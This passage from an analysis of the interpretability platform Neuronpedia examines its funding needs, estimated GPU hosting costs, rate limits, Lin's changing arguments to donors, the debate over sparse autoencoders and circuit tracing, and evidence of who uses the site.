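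Lin described $250,000 as close to the minimum and warned that anything less would leave no cushion for adding much data or many features. He said $500,000 would be ideal because he could then delegate many tasks to contractors and build several features at once. He didn't itemize the extra $250,000, but if all of it had gone to contractors, his budget for them would have been about eight times larger.

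### Why the site probably costs more to run now

In early 2024, Neuronpedia ran GPT2-Small on ordinary processors. Lin wanted to add GPT2-XL, a larger version, but it needed a GPU with a lot of memory, which he said "gets expensive super fast".

The site now runs models much larger than GPT2-XL. In November 2025 it added Llama 3.3 70B, which Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* called "our biggest model yet". To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold all of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, in memory. At one byte per parameter, GPT2-Small's roughly 124 million parameters need about 0.12 gigabytes, and Llama's roughly 70 billion need about 70 gigabytes, over 550 times as much. Both need some extra memory while they run. NAIRR's *GPU Estimate*, a guide for researchers applying for computing time, explains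 that a model stores data about earlier tokens to avoid recomputing it at every step.

Some newer tools also need a second model. Neuronpedia uses one trained to translate Llama's internal activity into sentences. The version it shares on the model-hosting site Hugging Face has 71 billion parameters, so the two models together would need about 140 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

Neuronpedia doesn't publish its hosting bill, but an outsider's experiment allows a rough estimate. *How to deploy a tiny AI* describes a small version of Neuronpedia's steering feature, built out of curiosity about what the feature cost to run. The model had 7 billion parameters and needed 20 to 30 gigabytes of GPU memory. In November 2025, GPU rental cost an average of about 2 cents per hour for each gigabyte of memory. At that price, 70 gigabytes for Llama would cost about $12,000 a year.

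*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that Neuronpedia was running more than 20 models for live use by June 2026. If 20 models needed an average of 25 gigabytes each, renting the GPUs would cost about $88,000 a year. The average is a guess, since some of the models are much smaller than the one in the experiment and others are much larger. The real cost could be lower if models share GPUs or Neuronpedia gets a discount, and higher if it keeps spare machines for busy periods. The estimate is well above the $36,000 to $60,000 that Lin budgeted for servers and databases together in 2024.

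Storage is probably a much smaller part of the increase. The data Lin released from Neuronpedia in March 2025 covered 11 models and totaled more than four terabytes. It included over 60 million features and similar items, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations, records of how strongly a feature responded to a piece of text. By late November 2026, Neuronpedia's homepage listed 43 models, but the data had only grown to "five+ terabytes". That would fit on one ordinary hard drive, although a database that can search it quickly costs more.

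Explanations are harder to price. Lin and Chanin (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that auto-interp "can be expensive if using a frontier model" and that scoring the explanations costs even more. Fifty million explanations would cost $5,000 at a hundredth of a cent each and $500,000 at one cent each. Decode therefore has a good reason to use cheap models.

Decode gets some of its computing for free. Modal, a cloud computing company, provided the computing used to train two of the SAEs released in 2026. Lin and Chanin acknowledged the gift but didn't say what it was worth. Gifts like this reduce the cash Decode needs, but they don't appear in any total of its grants.

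Neuronpedia also limits how much each person can use:

- Neuronpedia's *Steering* sets a limit of 240 steering requests an hour.
- For the tool that translates internal activity into sentences, Lin and Chanin give a default of 120 requests an hour per user, each covering up to 16 tokens.
- When Neuronpedia began graphing the reasoning steps of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, prompts could be no longer than 64 tokens, according to Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

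Researchers can ask Neuronpedia for a higher request limit for free. The limits show that computing power is scarce, but they don't show how much Decode spends on it.

Better software has eased the shortage. In August 2026 Lin reported that Decode's new engine could process over 40 times as much as a standard software library when running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But he planned to use the gain to raise limits and host larger models, so the server bill may not fall.

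### How Lin's case to donors changed

In 2023, Lin argued that a game could get the public to help with AI safety and teach them about AI. He told Becker on Manifund that he wanted to redirect "the energy of millions of humans" into AI safety. The game produced thousands of explanations, a respectable number for a small experiment but far short of that ambition.

The research platform didn't need a mass audience. In his 2024 application, Lin argued that interpretability was producing more data than many researchers could handle without good engineers and equipment. Neuronpedia could generate and store the dashboards and run the models, so that each research group wouldn't have to do it separately. The site's current documentation, Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, similarly offers free tools with "no setup and no GPU".

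This is Lin's strongest argument because it doesn't depend on an exact estimate of AI risk. If an hour of a researcher's time costs $100, a $250,000 budget would pay for itself by saving 2,500 hours a year, or about an hour a week for each of 50 researchers. That seems achievable for a site that several major labs use. But the research also has to be worth doing, and Lin has never published an estimate of the hours saved.

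The case has become somewhat weaker since 2024, because AI can now do much of the engineering. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) acknowledge in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool is often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". In response, they started a public directory of such tools, which are otherwise hard to find. But Neuronpedia's free inference is still useful to people who can't afford their own GPU.

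Other services also let researchers share the cost of large models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets many researchers run experiments on models it has already loaded. Its users write their experiments in code, whereas Neuronpedia also works in a browser. The two are partly complementary, since Neuronpedia has used NDIF's software to run several of its own models. But a donor should count only the time that Neuronpedia saves researchers compared with what they would otherwise use.

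When Lin open-sourced Neuronpedia in 2025, he gave donors a much more ambitious argument. He wrote that if the site could raise the probability of a good outcome from advanced AI "by even 0.01%", the expected value would be "many, many current and future lives".

About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. If a donor is willing to spend $5,000 to save a life, a $250,000 budget has to save 50 lives on average to be worthwhile. That would take a reduction of only about 0.0000006 percentage points, or about 1/16,000 of Lin's figure.

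But Lin gave no evidence for the 0.01% figure, and nobody can reliably distinguish it from a number 16,000 times smaller, or from zero. The effect could even be negative. Lin and Bloom acknowledged in 2024 that SAE research might help people develop unsafe AI, although they thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

The argument also lacks a comparison with other uses of the money. Someone could claim a 0.01% effect for almost any AI safety project, and most of Neuronpedia's likely donors already want to fund AI safety. They need to know whether Neuronpedia is a better choice than, say, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. The Long-Term Future Fund made such a comparison when it decided to be stricter with applications in Neuronpedia's field.

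Decode repeats the 0.01% argument word for word on its page at Every.org, a website for donating to charities. The page doesn't list a budget, fundraising target or total raised. In the only visible donor comment, David Chanin calls Neuronpedia "amazing". Chanin develops SAELens, one of the projects the page raises money for. A prospective donor would learn more from Lin's old Manifund application.

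### Do neurons and features help make AI safer?

Makiievskyi asked in 2023 why a model couldn't name its own neurons, and models did go on to write most of Neuronpedia's explanations. The game's players had written perhaps 10,000 or 20,000 of the 50 million explanations on the site by March 2025, depending on which of Lin's figures one uses.

His doubt about whether naming neurons helps safety is harder to settle. Lin's example was reducing a model's violent tendencies from the inside, and something similar now exists. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) presents a demonstration that Neuronpedia built with Anthropic. Visitors can compare the ordinary Llama 70B with a version kept from drifting too far from its usual character as an assistant. The restricted version gives fewer harmful or flattering answers, though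 it is "not unbreakable", according to the post.

This is a better answer to Makiievskyi than Lin could give in 2023, but it only partly supports the case for Neuronpedia. The method, which uses a pattern of activity across many neurons, came from Anthropic's research program, and Neuronpedia made it easy to try. There is still little evidence that browsing millions of labeled features has made any widely used AI system safer.

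In 2025, critics also began to question SAEs, the method that had replaced single neurons on the site. Stanford researchers released AxBench, a test of ways to control what a model writes, and reported that even simple methods beat SAEs. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, reported negative results from using SAEs on practical tasks and gave SAEs a lower priority. If SAEs don't work well, many of Neuronpedia's dashboards describe features that researchers have little reason to look at.

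The dispute continues. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a page by an adviser to two of the AxBench researchers, mentions a newer paper arguing that SAEs can outperform simple methods. The adviser responded with a song mocking both sides.

The labs haven't abandoned SAEs either. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, and Chanin and colleagues count more than 64 million features from it on Neuronpedia, including some from transcoders, a related kind of network. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work by its fellows, who call SAEs "a valuable tool" and are trying to extend them. Nanda presumably knew the negative results well, but still gave $6,800 for SAELens and other Decode projects five months later.

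Neuronpedia has also done something to help people find out whether SAEs work, as Lin and Bloom hoped in 2024. It hosts AxBench, and Lin added a way to search AxBench's "concepts" as an alternative to SAE features.

The site has also expanded into other methods, most prominently circuit tracing, which graphs the steps by which a model reaches an answer. Lin gives the example of a model completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, and then to the state's capital, Austin. A visitor can test this by suppressing a step. The model outputs "Albany", the capital of New York, if the "Texas" step is suppressed, and "Texas" if the "capital" step is. Lin considers this strong evidence for the explanation, but not proof.

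The doubts about SAEs partly apply to circuit tracing too, because it usually relies on transcoders, which also split a model's activity into sparse features. Several of the 2026 additions depend less on this approach. The Jacobian lens, which shows concepts a model is using but hasn't written down, was available for 36 models by July, according to Neuronpedia. The tool that translates internal activity into sentences doesn't need SAEs either, but Lin and Chanin warn that its explanations can be wrong.

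This variety protects donors if one method fails. It also makes it harder for them to know what they are paying for, since a 2024 grant for SAE dashboards would have helped build a site that now does many other things.

### Who uses Neuronpedia?

The best evidence of use comes from other research groups. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) sends readers to Neuronpedia to explore the graphs. Hanna helped lead that project. He and his coauthors had found existing tools complicated and "spread across multiple libraries" (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, *circuit-tracer*, 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode then wrote a joint review of circuit tracing, for which four teams split the building and testing of eleven types of transcoder.

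These groups could presumably build their own websites, so their choice to use Neuronpedia is some evidence of its quality. Neuronpedia can also outlast a company's own service. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B through its own demo and programming interface, but both have been deprecated, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Neuronpedia had added the same SAE three months earlier and still lists it.

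Independent researchers use the site too. Giuseppe Birardi used it to check an automated way of simplifying circuit graphs, which Neuronpedia featured in November 2025. Michael Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences, wrote a program that looks for recurring patterns in Neuronpedia's graphs, and Melissa Wessel built a tool for comparing two features side by side. Lin and colleagues presented both tools in April 2026.

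Total usage is less clear. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) reported a record 100,000 requests in one day from other people's programs, and almost 5,000 circuit graphs made by users about two weeks after Anthropic announced the tool. These are Lin's own counts, and they don't show how many people were involved. One script sending slightly more than one request a second would reach 100,000 in a day.

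Counts of users or requests still wouldn't show whether Neuronpedia had made research faster. Lin's 2024 application included plans for two technical notes that would be more useful. They were due that July and October, and each was to include three case studies of research that the site had sped up. Lin didn't mention either note in his later updates on Manifund.
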